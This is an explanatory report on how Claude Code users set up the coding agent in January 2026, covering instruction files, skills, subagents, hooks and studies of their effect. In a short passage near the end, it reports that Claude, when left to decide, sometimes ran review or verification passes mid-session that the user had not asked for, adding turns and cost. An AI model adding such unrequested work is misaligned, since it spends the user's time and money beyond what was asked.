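# How Claude Code users extended and configured the tool in January 2026

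## What Claude Code is and what happened in January 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the program lets one of Anthropic's Claude AI models read files, run commands and edit code on the user's computer until the task is finished. Anthropic opened it to the public in May 2025. Its use spread quickly the following winter, after the company released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. By January 2026, people were sharing instruction files, add-on programs and folders of settings for it.

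Anthropic uses the term "agentic coding" for work in which the AI reads files, runs commands and makes changes by itself while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text that the user has to copy and apply. The difference comes from the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model tools and controls what text it receives. Users cannot retrain Claude, but they can change much of the harness, and the setups people published in January 2026 consisted mostly of such changes.

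The original version runs in a terminal, a window where the user types commands and the computer prints the results as text. Programmers use terminals to install software, search through files and test their code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can run any command there that the user could, so the tool also suits tasks other than programming, such as sorting documents or researching a topic.

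### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one request through the program. The user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code works correctly.) Claude Code sends the model this request along with its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that specifies an action, in this case running the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then sends calls to read auth.ts and the test file, and Claude Code returns their contents. Next the model sends calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model's fourth reply is a one-line report that the bug is gone. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

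The basic loop has no independent check that the job is done. It ends when the model stops calling tools, so it will end early if the model wrongly treats a task as complete, and an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep it running for a long time. Developers who build their own programs on the loop can cap the number of turns or the money spent. With a cap of two tool-using turns, the example would have stopped before the edit. A user can also refuse a tool call. The model receives the refusal in place of the tool's result and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

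Every step adds text, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, chunks of text that may be a short word or a piece of a longer one. The window holds the user's messages, the files the model has read, the output of the commands it has run, and its standing instructions. The model retains nothing between calls, so Claude Code sends it the accumulated history again on each turn. A long error log therefore keeps taking up room long after it is needed.

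When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Starting a new session clears the history, which is useful between unrelated tasks, but anything the user wants to carry into the next session must be saved in a file.

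### Where a user can step in

Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* describes most of the ways users can change what happens in the loop. They can also use permission rules, which control what the agent may do without asking.

| Place | What the user adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md) | Standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every session | "Run tests before committing" |
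| Slash command | A saved prompt that the user runs by typing its name after a slash | `/review` starts a code review |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it | A guide to the team's database |
| Subagent | A helper agent that works in its own context window and reports back | Reads many files, returns the key findings |
| Hook | A command that runs automatically at a set event | A style checker runs after every edit |
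| Permission rule | A setting that allows an action, blocks it or makes the agent ask first | Tests may run without approval |
| MCP server | A program that offers outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol | Search a database, post to Slack |
| Plugin | An installable package of the items above | A second project gets the same setup |

These differ in how reliably they restrict Claude. A user might write in CLAUDE.md that Claude must never edit the file that stores a project's passwords. The model reads this as text, and Anthropic describes such a line as a request, not a guarantee. A hook that blocks the edit works whatever the model does, because Claude Code runs the hook itself.

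They also take up different amounts of the context window. Claude Code sends the instruction file with every request. A skill adds only its description until the agent needs the rest, and a hook adds nothing unless it returns text. Anthropic advises against setting everything up in advance. It suggests adding a rule to CLAUDE.md once Claude has got the same convention wrong twice, and building a plugin when a second project needs the same setup.

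### From Opus 4.5 to the January rush

Most of these extension points existed before the rush, but the model was new. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes the pairing of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code as a key moment for programming with AI. The essay's author had written code for almost four decades and stopped writing it by hand in late 2025. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools almost daily, wrote on 4 January that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were incremental improvements that had nonetheless crossed "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve much harder coding problems.

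Opus 4.5 was not the only leading model. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, recalled that the title of best model, which people awarded mostly on feel, changed hands five times that November among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The excitement still settled on Claude Code, perhaps partly because of how Anthropic built it. *Claude Code Hits Different*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, likens Anthropic's approach to Apple's, with the model and the software around it built to fit each other. Timing probably helped too. The hosts of Changelog, a podcast for software developers, remembered that Anthropic had doubled usage limits over the holidays, when many programmers had time to experiment.

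In a post of 27 December, reproduced by Willison (2025), Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, said he had merged 259 pull requests (batches of proposed changes to a project) in thirty days. He said they added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written all the code. Line counts are a poor measure of the code's worth, and Cherny is hardly a typical user, but he was describing work on a real product. On 2 January he posted a thread about how he used the tool, which readers shared for weeks.

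The post that spread furthest came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on access to its Gemini models, which compete with Claude. On 3 January, she wrote on X that her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate many AI agents. She had described the problem to Claude Code, and in an hour it "generated what we built last year". PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026) reported that the post had 5.4 million views within hours.

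Dogan later qualified the story, though the first version was the one that spread. In a follow-up quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no proprietary details. On 4 January she added, according to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), that Google had built several versions over the year without a clear winner, and that Claude Code had produced a toy version from the best surviving ideas. It was a useful starting point but not fit for production. Much of the team's year had gone into finding out which ideas were good, and Dogan already knew this when she wrote the prompt. She was also starting from nothing, which Interconnects found easier with these models than adding a feature to a large existing product with its own quality standards. Her case is good evidence that an expert could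 turn a settled design into a working draft in an hour, but it does not show that Claude Code did a year of engineering in that time.

By the middle of the month, the press was covering Claude Code. An episode of Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots, *Why the Tech World Is Going Crazy for Claude Code* (2026), discussed why a coding tool had people asking whether this was artificial general intelligence. *Claude Codes #3* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, collected more of the coverage. The Wall Street Journal reported that even "non-nerds" were impressed. Analysts at Morgan Stanley said that Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's new agent for general office work, dominated their conversations with investors. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said that all but one person in his office had moved to Claude Code with Opus 4.5, whereas a year earlier they would all have been using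 OpenAI's models.

### How much use grew

The best available figure comes from Anthropic, which said on 12 February 2026, while announcing a $30 billion funding round, that the number of weekly active Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January. It also said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, had more than doubled over the same period to above $2.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported the same numbers. ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave no count of users, so outsiders can't tell what the user figure doubled from. Part of the doubling may also be people going back to work, since many professional programmers were on holiday on 1 January.

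Anthropic also cited an outside estimate that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and that this share had doubled in a month. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the same figure in a post. Mowshowitz quoted the post in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* and commented that the true share must be higher, since the figure covers only commits that carry Claude Code's label. Claude Code adds the label by default, but users can turn it off. The estimate also leaves out private projects, where companies do most of their work, and counts trivial and large changes equally.

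Other signs of demand from January are harder to interpret. Morgan Stanley pointed to steep growth on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, and to anecdotes that the launch of Cowork had crashed Opus 4.5. But Mowshowitz noted reports that a faulty software deployment had caused the worst of the outage that ended on 14 January. He also warned that the OpenRouter numbers might reflect a change in enforcement. Anthropic had just shut out some rival programs that used Claude Code's login to draw on their users' cheap monthly subscriptions, which violated its terms. Some of those users presumably moved to paid access through services like OpenRouter, and others to Claude Code itself.

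The growth has lasted beyond the winter. As of November 2026, Claude Code runs in the terminal, code editors, a desktop app, the web and Slack. In current versions, the terminal and the VS Code editor start by default in an "auto" mode, where a classifier blocks risky actions instead of the tool asking the user about each one. That same month, Willison wrote that most changes to his own projects now arrive as pull requests from Claude Code or OpenAI's rival tool, Codex.

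### Where the accounts of January come from

Anthropic's figures show roughly how many people came to the tool, but not how they set it up. Mowshowitz's series is the fullest record of their setups. The first post, *Claude Codes*, appeared in the second week of January 2026, just after version 2.1.0 of Claude Code. *Claude Coworks* (2026) followed a week later, the third post came after the mid-January outage, and the fourth went up in early February, the day after Anthropic announced Opus 4.6. Each one collects dozens of posts, mostly from X, and adds Mowshowitz's comments and notes on his own projects.

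He is openly enthusiastic but not credulous. In the second post he guesses that the code Claude writes for him would horrify professionals. In the third he repeats a claim that a startup took three weeks to copy a supplier's product after the supplier raised its price from $70,000 to $170,000 a year, then adds, "Or at least, that's the story." Many of the items he collects are no better supported than this claim.

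In his thread of 2 January, Cherny described his own setup as "surprisingly vanilla", though it included several copies of Claude working in parallel, saved commands, subagents and a connection to Slack. He knows the tool better than almost anyone, but he also had a product to promote. His claim that giving Claude a way to check its work doubles or triples the quality of the result is an estimate from experience, not a measurement.

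Posts like these are good evidence that a particular setup existed and that somebody found it worth sharing, but they don't reliably show how common it was or whether it saved time. Where the author published the files, anyone can compare them with Anthropic's documentation. People who enjoy adjusting their tools write about it more than people who just install the program and use it, and people who quickly gave up rarely post. Companies accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue by February, but the posts that circulated in January came largely from individuals, people promoting their own add-ons, and Anthropic's staff.

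## Written instructions the agent reads: CLAUDE.md files

Anthropic tells new users to start with a CLAUDE.md file and add other extensions later. The file is plain text, usually headings and short instructions such as "Use pnpm, not npm" (two programs for installing JavaScript packages). With this file, users don't have to repeat themselves in each new session.

### Where the files live and when they load

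A user can have several of these files at once. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the four locations below, plus a company-wide file that an IT department can install on employees' machines.

| File | Whom it covers | When Claude Code loads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, in the user's home folder | One person, in every project | At the start of every session |
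| `CLAUDE.md` in the project's top folder | Everyone who works on the project | At the start of every session there |
| `CLAUDE.local.md` in the same folder | One person, in that project only | At the start of every session there |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | Anyone who works on that part | When Claude reads a file in that subfolder |

Claude Code joins the files together. If a user starts it in `shop/checkout`, it loads `shop/CLAUDE.md` first and `shop/checkout/CLAUDE.md` second, each followed by any local notes in the same folder. It loads `shop/checkout/tests/CLAUDE.md` only when Claude opens a file in `tests`. A narrower file does not override a broader one, so if the personal file asks for tabs and the project file asks for spaces, the model receives both instructions and may follow either.

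Other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, look for a file named AGENTS.md. In January, Claude Code did not look for it. Teams that also used one of those agents could write a CLAUDE.md containing only the line `@AGENTS.md`, which imports the other file. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly when a project has no CLAUDE.md.

The `/init` command has Claude look through the project and draft a CLAUDE.md file with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. An Anthropic course recommends cutting the draft down to what a new colleague would need on the first day, including the things Claude keeps getting wrong. Users have to add notes on those mistakes by hand, since they aren't recorded in the code that `/init` reads.

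Claude Code sends the file with every request, so an 800-word file adds 36,000 words of input over a session of 45 calls. Caching makes the repeats cheaper, but the text still takes up room in the context window, even when the user has asked about something unrelated. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and warns that the model follows longer files less reliably. Splitting a long file into imported pieces doesn't save any room, because Claude Code loads the pieces too. Moving instructions into a `.claude/rules` folder and labelling them with the files they concern does help, because a rule labelled `src/api/**/*.ts` loads only when Claude works on a matching file.

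### One shared file, corrected in review

Everyone on Cherny's team contributes to a single CLAUDE.md, kept at the top of the project and stored in Git, the system most programmers use to track and share changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips*, the team's main practice is to add to the file whenever Claude does something wrong. To have Claude write the line itself, the engineers end their corrections with "Update your CLAUDE.md so you don't make that mistake again."

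They also add rules while reviewing each other's code. Once a team has connected Claude to GitHub, a reviewer can tag @claude in a pull request comment and ask it to change the CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic's example uses TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks the kind of value each variable holds. TypeScript has two common ways to limit a value to a fixed set of options, and teams have preferences between them. An enum defines a named group, as in `enum Status { Open, Closed }`. A literal union lists the allowed strings, as in `type Status = "open" | "closed"`.

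In the example, the reviewer finds an enum, asks for a string instead, and adds, "@claude add to CLAUDE.md to never use enums, always prefer literal unions". Claude writes the rule into the file as part of the review, and the rule enters the shared copy of the project when the team merges the pull request. Suppose a colleague who hasn't heard about the discussion then downloads that copy and asks Claude Code to give support tickets a priority level. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at launch, so the rule is already in the context window, and the model should write `type Priority = "low" | "high"`.

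The instruction can still fail if a colleague hasn't downloaded the latest copy of the file or if the model doesn't follow the rule. A style checker that rejects enums would be more dependable. The line also leaves out why the reviewer wanted the rule, so it's hard to judge later whether the team still needs it.

Anthropic calls the practice "Compounding Engineering", on the theory that each correction improves every later session. According to Traces' *Summary* of a podcast interview with Cherny, his personal file has only two lines, one about merging pull requests automatically and one about posting them to the team's Slack channel. His other instructions are in the shared file.

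### Automatic notes and where to read them

In January, Siqi Chen, a start-up founder, offered Claudeception, a skill that collects lessons without a reviewer. Mowshowitz listed it as `/claude-continuous-learning`. Cult of Claude's *Claudeception* reproduces Chen's description of the problem, in which a user and an agent spend an hour on an obscure error, the session ends, and they spend another hour when the error next appears. With the skill installed, Claude considers as it works whether it has found something worth keeping and, if so, saves it as a new skill, which Claude Code can load when a similar problem comes up. A sample skill in a copy of the project on cnb.cool explains how to deal with a database tool that opens too many connections. Another user, Ryan Carson, scheduled this kind of learning to run every night.

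The obvious objection is that the notes pile up. Mowshowitz passed on Claude's assessment that the skill could suit people who constantly learn new things about a codebase, but that the overhead and the risk of clutter were real. Chen had anticipated this, and the instructions tell Claude not to save anything that it could look up in documentation, that applies to only one case, or that it hasn't tested. They also tell it to consider whether the note would help someone who hits the problem in six months. The filtering therefore depends on Claude's guess about what will be useful later. Even a good note adds overhead, because Claude Code adds a short description of each skill to later sessions. Nobody seems to have measured whether the saved hours outweigh this. skills.sh's *Claudeception* (2026), a directory entry first recorded on 20 January, shows 2,400 GitHub stars but only 42 installations.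 The installation count probably misses people who copied the project straight from GitHub, but the star count reflects interest and doesn't show how many people used the skill.

Anthropic later built a similar feature, auto memory, into Claude Code. Claude saves notes on the user's preferences and corrections, on current work, and on where to find outside information. To limit clutter, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is shorter. If the index exceeds that limit, Claude Code returns an error that includes an instruction for Claude to rewrite it. The notes stay on one computer, so they don't replace a team's shared file.

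Mowshowitz recommended pairing Claude Code with Obsidian, a note-taking app that works on ordinary folders of Markdown files (text with simple marks for headings and lists). In Obsidian, the user can browse, search and edit the same files that Claude reads and changes from the terminal, with no special connection between the two programs. A plugin can put a terminal inside Obsidian, but Mowshowitz saw no mechanical advantage in it. Another user called the combination "vibe note taking". Mowshowitz disagreed with the spirit of that, arguing that users should be deliberate about their notes and keep improving them for both themselves and Claude.

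### What people put in the files

*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 253 CLAUDE.md files from 242 projects. Most files had one main heading with several sections under it, and the most common contents were commands, technical notes and descriptions of the software's architecture.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reported a much larger count in October 2026. Of 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, 26.3% had a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular projects. The median project's instructions had 818 words, though a tenth of projects had more than 3,000. About half of the statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions, commands and pointers to other documents. The most common specific rule, found in about half of the projects, was that the agent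 should check its work before declaring it done. At least 11.5% of the instruction sets still had the opening line that Claude Code's `/init` writes. AI models did most of the classifying, and Zarzycki's own hand-coding matched their subject labels only 43–50% of the time, so the figures for particular topics are rough.

Zarzycki also found that 74% of instructions came without a reason. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that the files grow because these reasons are missing. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. People seldom removed instructions one at a time. Two-thirds of the instructions they removed disappeared in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file.

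This happens because adding a rule is easy and removing one safely is hard. Two rules may prevent the same mistake, so deleting either one seems harmless, but deleting both brings the mistake back. To be certain which rules are unnecessary, a maintainer would have to test every combination, and 39 rules have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. Someone who remembers why a rule is there can skip the tests, but people forget. The histories fit this explanation, since people were less likely to delete older instructions. If rules mainly went out of date, older ones should have been more likely to be deleted.

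Chakrabarti then ran an experiment using writing tasks with hidden requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. One AI model maintained a set of instructions for a second model, with only partial feedback on its failures. After 51 rounds, the instruction sets were about three times as long as the originals. When the first model could add comments recording why it had added each instruction, they ended only 1.4% longer. Both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so in this test the comments kept the instructions short without making them work better. But in a small test on real projects, pruning with the help of comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

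Users can already put such reasons in CLAUDE.md, in comments between `<!--` and `-->`. Claude Code removes these comments before it sends the file to the model, so they take up no context. Anyone who opens the file to edit it, including Claude, still sees them.

### Whether the files help

Three controlled tests from 2026 compared agents with and without instruction files. In January, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, starting each from the project's state before the change (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). They measured time and tokens but not whether the code was correct, though they did check that 50 of the results were real attempts.

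In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did measure success, using tests that the agent never saw. They ran Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex (with two different models). For 300 tasks from popular projects without instruction files, they had each agent generate a file with its recommended command, such as `/init`. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added instruction files. On these tasks, they compared the developers' files with generated files and with no file.

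Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested coding agents on 17 tasks from three projects, using both Claude Code and Codex for 15 of them. Each agent did each task three times without a context file, three times with the full file, and three times with notes it could look up.

| Test | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lulla and colleagues, projects' own files | Not measured | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17% |
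| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | Down 0.5% on popular projects and 2% on the others, neither significant | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Up 2.4%, not significant | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code with the full file | 55.6% passed, against 53.3% without | No clear change overall |
| Khatri, Codex with the full file | 56.9% passed, against 58.8% without | No clear change |

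The two studies that measured success both found that the files made little difference to it. Some later summaries make the result sound worse. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), for instance, reports that Gloaguen and colleagues found the files tended to reduce success, but the drop with generated files was well within what chance could produce.

The two studies do conflict on cost, partly because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues found savings in time and in the text the model wrote. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the total cost, including the text the model read, which an instruction file adds to. In Lulla and colleagues' own data, the median total number of tokens rose by about 1%, although the average fell by 10%. The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues allowed no change over 100 lines and picked projects whose files explained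 the code's structure and conventions. They suggest that these explanations saved the agent some exploring. Gloaguen and colleagues set no such limit, and their agents explored more and ran more tests when they had a file. The agents were following the files' instructions. For example, they used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, agents also did better with files written by developers than with generated ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Developers can add things that aren't in the code, whereas a generated file largely repeats what the agent could find there. Overviews of the project did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Claude Code was the only agent that did no better with the developers' files than with no file at all.

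Khatri looked at tasks that the agents had nearly solved and found that they mostly lacked engineering skill rather than information. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. Project notes would rarely prevent such mistakes. One project's file did contain a useful warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the work took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks and could be chance.

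None of these results rules out a modest benefit. Khatri calculated that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect more than four times in ten. The success tests also can't detect much of what teams use the files for. Code with an enum and code with a literal union would both pass, so a rule about which one to use wouldn't affect the result even if the agent followed it perfectly.

How often agents follow the rules varies between experiments. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reviews several. In one, agents complied with 67% of rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and with 88% when software outside the model checked them. Outdated rules can also do damage. In another of the experiments, by Xu and Wu, Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices, until the researchers added a sentence that steered them back to the code. McMillan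 ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's advice about headings and bullet points.

### Shorter files for newer models

By the summer, the Claude Code team was recommending fewer instructions. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is a July conversation with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the product. They had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions Anthropic gives the model, by 80% for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later models. Shihipar said long lists of things not to do had constrained these models too much. The models treat a prohibition as a very strong signal, and it can confuse them when it conflicts with a later request from the user.

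Wu gave the example of a rule to check every change to a web page by running the site, which is sensible for a redesign but wasteful for changing one phrase. She advised looking for such exceptions and softening the wording until the instruction applies in every case. A weaker model might have lacked the judgement to handle the softer version, and Anthropic still gives older models the full prompt.

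The evidence for this advice comes mostly from companies' internal tests. Wu and Shihipar described extensive testing but gave no scores. Willison noted that OpenAI gives the same advice for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that shorter system prompts raised scores on a sample of its coding tests by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by at least 41%. These results are for companies' system prompts, not users' project files. As evidence against the advice, Zarzycki cited a preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which prohibitions helped agents, although random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

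Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advises against storing every known practice in CLAUDE.md and suggests a tree of files that Claude can load when it needs them. This saves context, but it works only if Claude opens the right file. In one experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents given no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so a rule that applies to everything still belongs in the main file.

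Cherny has gone further, telling Claude Code users, "every 6 months delete your Claude MD", according to Hills, who writes a newsletter about AI. His team does the same with its own prompt, according to The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*. They delete everything, watch where the model fails, and add back only the lines that fix those failures. This is easy for one person with a side project, but on a large team the failures may turn up as bugs in somebody else's work. The file may also grow back. In the 52 files whose first mass rewrite Chakrabarti could follow, the number of instructions grew by 4.8% per commit afterwards, compared with 2.8% before.

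People who added a rule to their file after each mistake in January were writing for Opus 4.5. Their files probably mix corrections of that model's habits with facts about the project, and the corrections are more likely to be out of date. "Always run all the tests before you finish" may now be unnecessary, and it is slow in a project where the tests take 20 minutes. The warning that they take 20 minutes is still useful, because no model would otherwise have that information. The rule against enums is also worth keeping while the team has that preference, though a sentence explaining the preference would work better for newer models than "never".

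Current versions of Claude Code can help with the sorting. The command `/doctor prompt-audit` has Claude look for instructions aimed at older models, references to files that no longer exist, and rules that contradict each other. Claude then proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. A separate `/doctor` check suggests cutting folder listings and overviews, which Claude can work out from the code, and keeping warnings, reasons and unusual conventions.

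## Reusable procedures: slash commands, skills and subagents

Claude Code sends the CLAUDE.md file with every request, so the file suits facts and rules that always apply. A procedure needed only occasionally, such as the steps for releasing a new version, wastes space there. In January 2026, users could instead save procedures as slash commands, skills or subagents. Each is a text file of instructions, usually with a short header of settings. They differ in what starts them and in how much of the main context window they fill.

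### What each format loads

| Format | File | What starts it | What it adds to the main context window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slash command | `.claude/commands/deploy.md` | The user types `/deploy` | The full text, once the user runs it |
| Skill | `.claude/skills/deploy/SKILL.md`, with any scripts or reference files beside it | Claude matches the description to the task, or the user types `/deploy` | The description in every request, and the full text once the skill loads |
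| Subagent | `.claude/agents/reviewer.md` | Claude hands over a task, by itself or because the user asked | The handover and the summary that comes back |

All three can also go in the `.claude` folder in the user's home folder, where they apply to every project. Claude Code combines CLAUDE.md files from different places, but if two commands, skills or subagents have the same name, it uses only one. According to Anthropic, a personal skill overrides a project skill of the same name, while a project subagent overrides a personal one.

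A minimal SKILL.md might look like this:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from recent commits. Use when the user asks for release notes or a changelog.
---

1. Run `git describe --tags --abbrev=0` to find the last released version.
2. Read the commits since then with `git log`.
3. Group the changes under "New", "Fixed" and "Removed". Leave out anything users won't notice.
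4. Write the result to RELEASE_NOTES.md.
```

At the start of a session, Claude Code gives the model only the skill's name and description. If the user then types, "Write up what's changed since the last release," the model can match the request to the skill and call it, and Claude Code sends back the four steps. If a step mentions another file in the folder, such as a template, the model opens that file only when it reaches that step.

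Claude decides whether to load a skill based on a description of a sentence or two, so a vague one such as "Helps with releases" may lead it to load the skill at the wrong time or not at all. A user who doesn't want Claude to make that decision can add `disable-model-invocation: true` to the skill's header. Claude Code then keeps the description out of the context window and runs the skill only when the user types its name. This makes sense for a skill that deploys a website.

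A subagent also saves room in the main session, by working in its own context window. If the user wants to know which of 60 files still call an old function, a subagent can read all 60 and send back a list. The reading still uses tokens, but the main session receives only the list. A custom subagent can have its own instructions and load chosen skills before it starts.

### Cherny's commit command

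In his thread of 2 January, Cherny said he kept slash commands for work that he repeats many times a day. His example was `/commit-push-pr`, which he and Claude used dozens of times daily. It saves the current changes in Git, uploads them and opens a pull request. The version Anthropic published begins by collecting information, with lines much like these:

```
- Current status: !`git status`
- Current changes: !`git diff HEAD`
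- Current branch: !`git branch --show-current`
```

Because of the exclamation mark, Claude Code runs the command itself and replaces it with the output before sending anything to the model. The first request to the model therefore already includes which files and lines have changed and which branch (line of development) the user is on. The rest of the file contains instructions for the model to create a new branch if necessary, make one commit, push it and open the pull request, all in a single reply.

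Without those three lines, the model would first have to reply with a tool call for `git status`. Claude Code would run it and send the whole conversation back with the result, and the model might then fetch the changes and the branch in the same way. The inline commands save one round trip if the model would have made all three calls together, and three if it would have made them one at a time, so the user waits less and Claude Code resends the history fewer times. The output takes up the same amount of context either way, except that a very large set of changes could take up more with inline commands, because the model can't request a shorter summary first. Cherny gave no timings, but at dozens of uses a day, saving even a few seconds each time would be noticeable.

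### Version 2.1.0 and the end of separate commands

Claude Code 2.1.0 came out on 7 January but crashed on startup. According to BestHub's *Claude Code 2.1.1 Recovers After Changelog Crash with Hot‑Reloaded Skills*, the cause was an error in the program's changelog. Anthropic went back to version 2.0.76 and then published a working 2.1.1.

The release changed skills in three main ways, which VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents* lists among its key additions:

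- Claude Code picks up a new or edited skill at once. Before, the user had to restart the session. A user can now ask Claude to write a skill, try it, and ask for a correction in the same conversation.
- A skill with `context: fork` in its header runs in a separate context, as a subagent does. A skill that reads hundreds of log entries no longer has to leave them all in the main session. Another setting chooses which type of subagent runs it.
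- A skill, command or subagent can declare its own hooks. A deployment skill could, for example, carry a check that applies while the skill is in use and not during ordinary work.

Users could also now start a skill by typing a slash and its name, which removed the most visible difference between skills and slash commands. Anthropic soon merged the two. *Extend Claude with Skills* (2026), a copy of the official documentation dated 29 January, already describes custom commands as part of skills. Existing command files kept working, so Cherny's team did not have to convert theirs. A team could save its deployment steps as either a command file or a skill, and users would type `/deploy` in both cases.

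*Merging Slash Commands into Skills in Claude Code* attributes the merge to simplicity and to a skill's ability to point to further files, which the model reads as it needs them. For a short saved prompt, choosing a command or a skill makes no practical difference. *Skills vs Custom Commands in Claude Code* (2026) says that both accept the placeholder `$ARGUMENTS`, which Claude Code replaces with whatever the user types after the name. If the file contains "Review the code in $ARGUMENTS", `/review payments` asks for a review of the payments code.

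Users were still confused after the merger. In May, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Claude Code as a Daily Driver*, by arps18, counted five ways to get a code review: a command, a skill, a subagent, a plugin or just asking for one. The commenter called them all variations on inserting a canned prompt and found that asking worked well enough. Another commenter compared skills to a kitchen junk drawer because the same format holds general design advice, strict checklists and instructions for using a tool. Cherny agreed about code review and said the team was consolidating everything into one built-in skill, `/code-review`.

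Skills and subagents are mostly "canned prompts", since the core of each is text that a user could have pasted. A skill can also carry scripts and settings, and a subagent changes what is in the model's context while it works. Saving the text is useful because people forget steps when they retype a long request.

When Claude was allowed to decide for itself whether to run a procedure, it sometimes started a review or verification pass in the middle of a session, adding turns and cost that the user hadn't asked for (Hingel, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Code v2.1.215*). Since v2.1.215, released in July, `/code-review` and `/verify` run only when the user calls them.

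### Code-simplifier

Cherny's thread also mentioned a subagent called code-simplifier, which he ran after Claude finished writing. Anthropic released it as a plugin about a week later. Mowshowitz put it first in his list of extensions.

The prompt gives the model the role of an expert in simplifying code and tells it to change how the code does something but never what it does. It should follow the standards in the project's CLAUDE.md and work only on recently changed code unless the user asks for more. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier* page lists the edits it should make: less nesting, less redundant code, clearer names, and no nested ternaries. A ternary squeezes a choice into one line, and a nested one puts a second choice inside the first:

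```
label = paid ? "Done" : late ? "Overdue" : "Open"
```

The agent would rewrite this line as a series of conditions, which is longer but counts as simpler because it is easier to read.

The prompt tells the model to follow the standards in CLAUDE.md, then lists examples of those standards from JavaScript and the web toolkit React. In a Python project, the model therefore receives conventions that the project's own file doesn't contain. BestHub's *How Claude’s Open‑Source Code‑Simplifier Agent Refactors Your JavaScript/TypeScript Code* warns that this can cause conflicts and points to a version that another developer adapted for other languages. The rule about preserving behaviour is only an instruction, so nothing confirms that the model followed it unless the user also runs tests.

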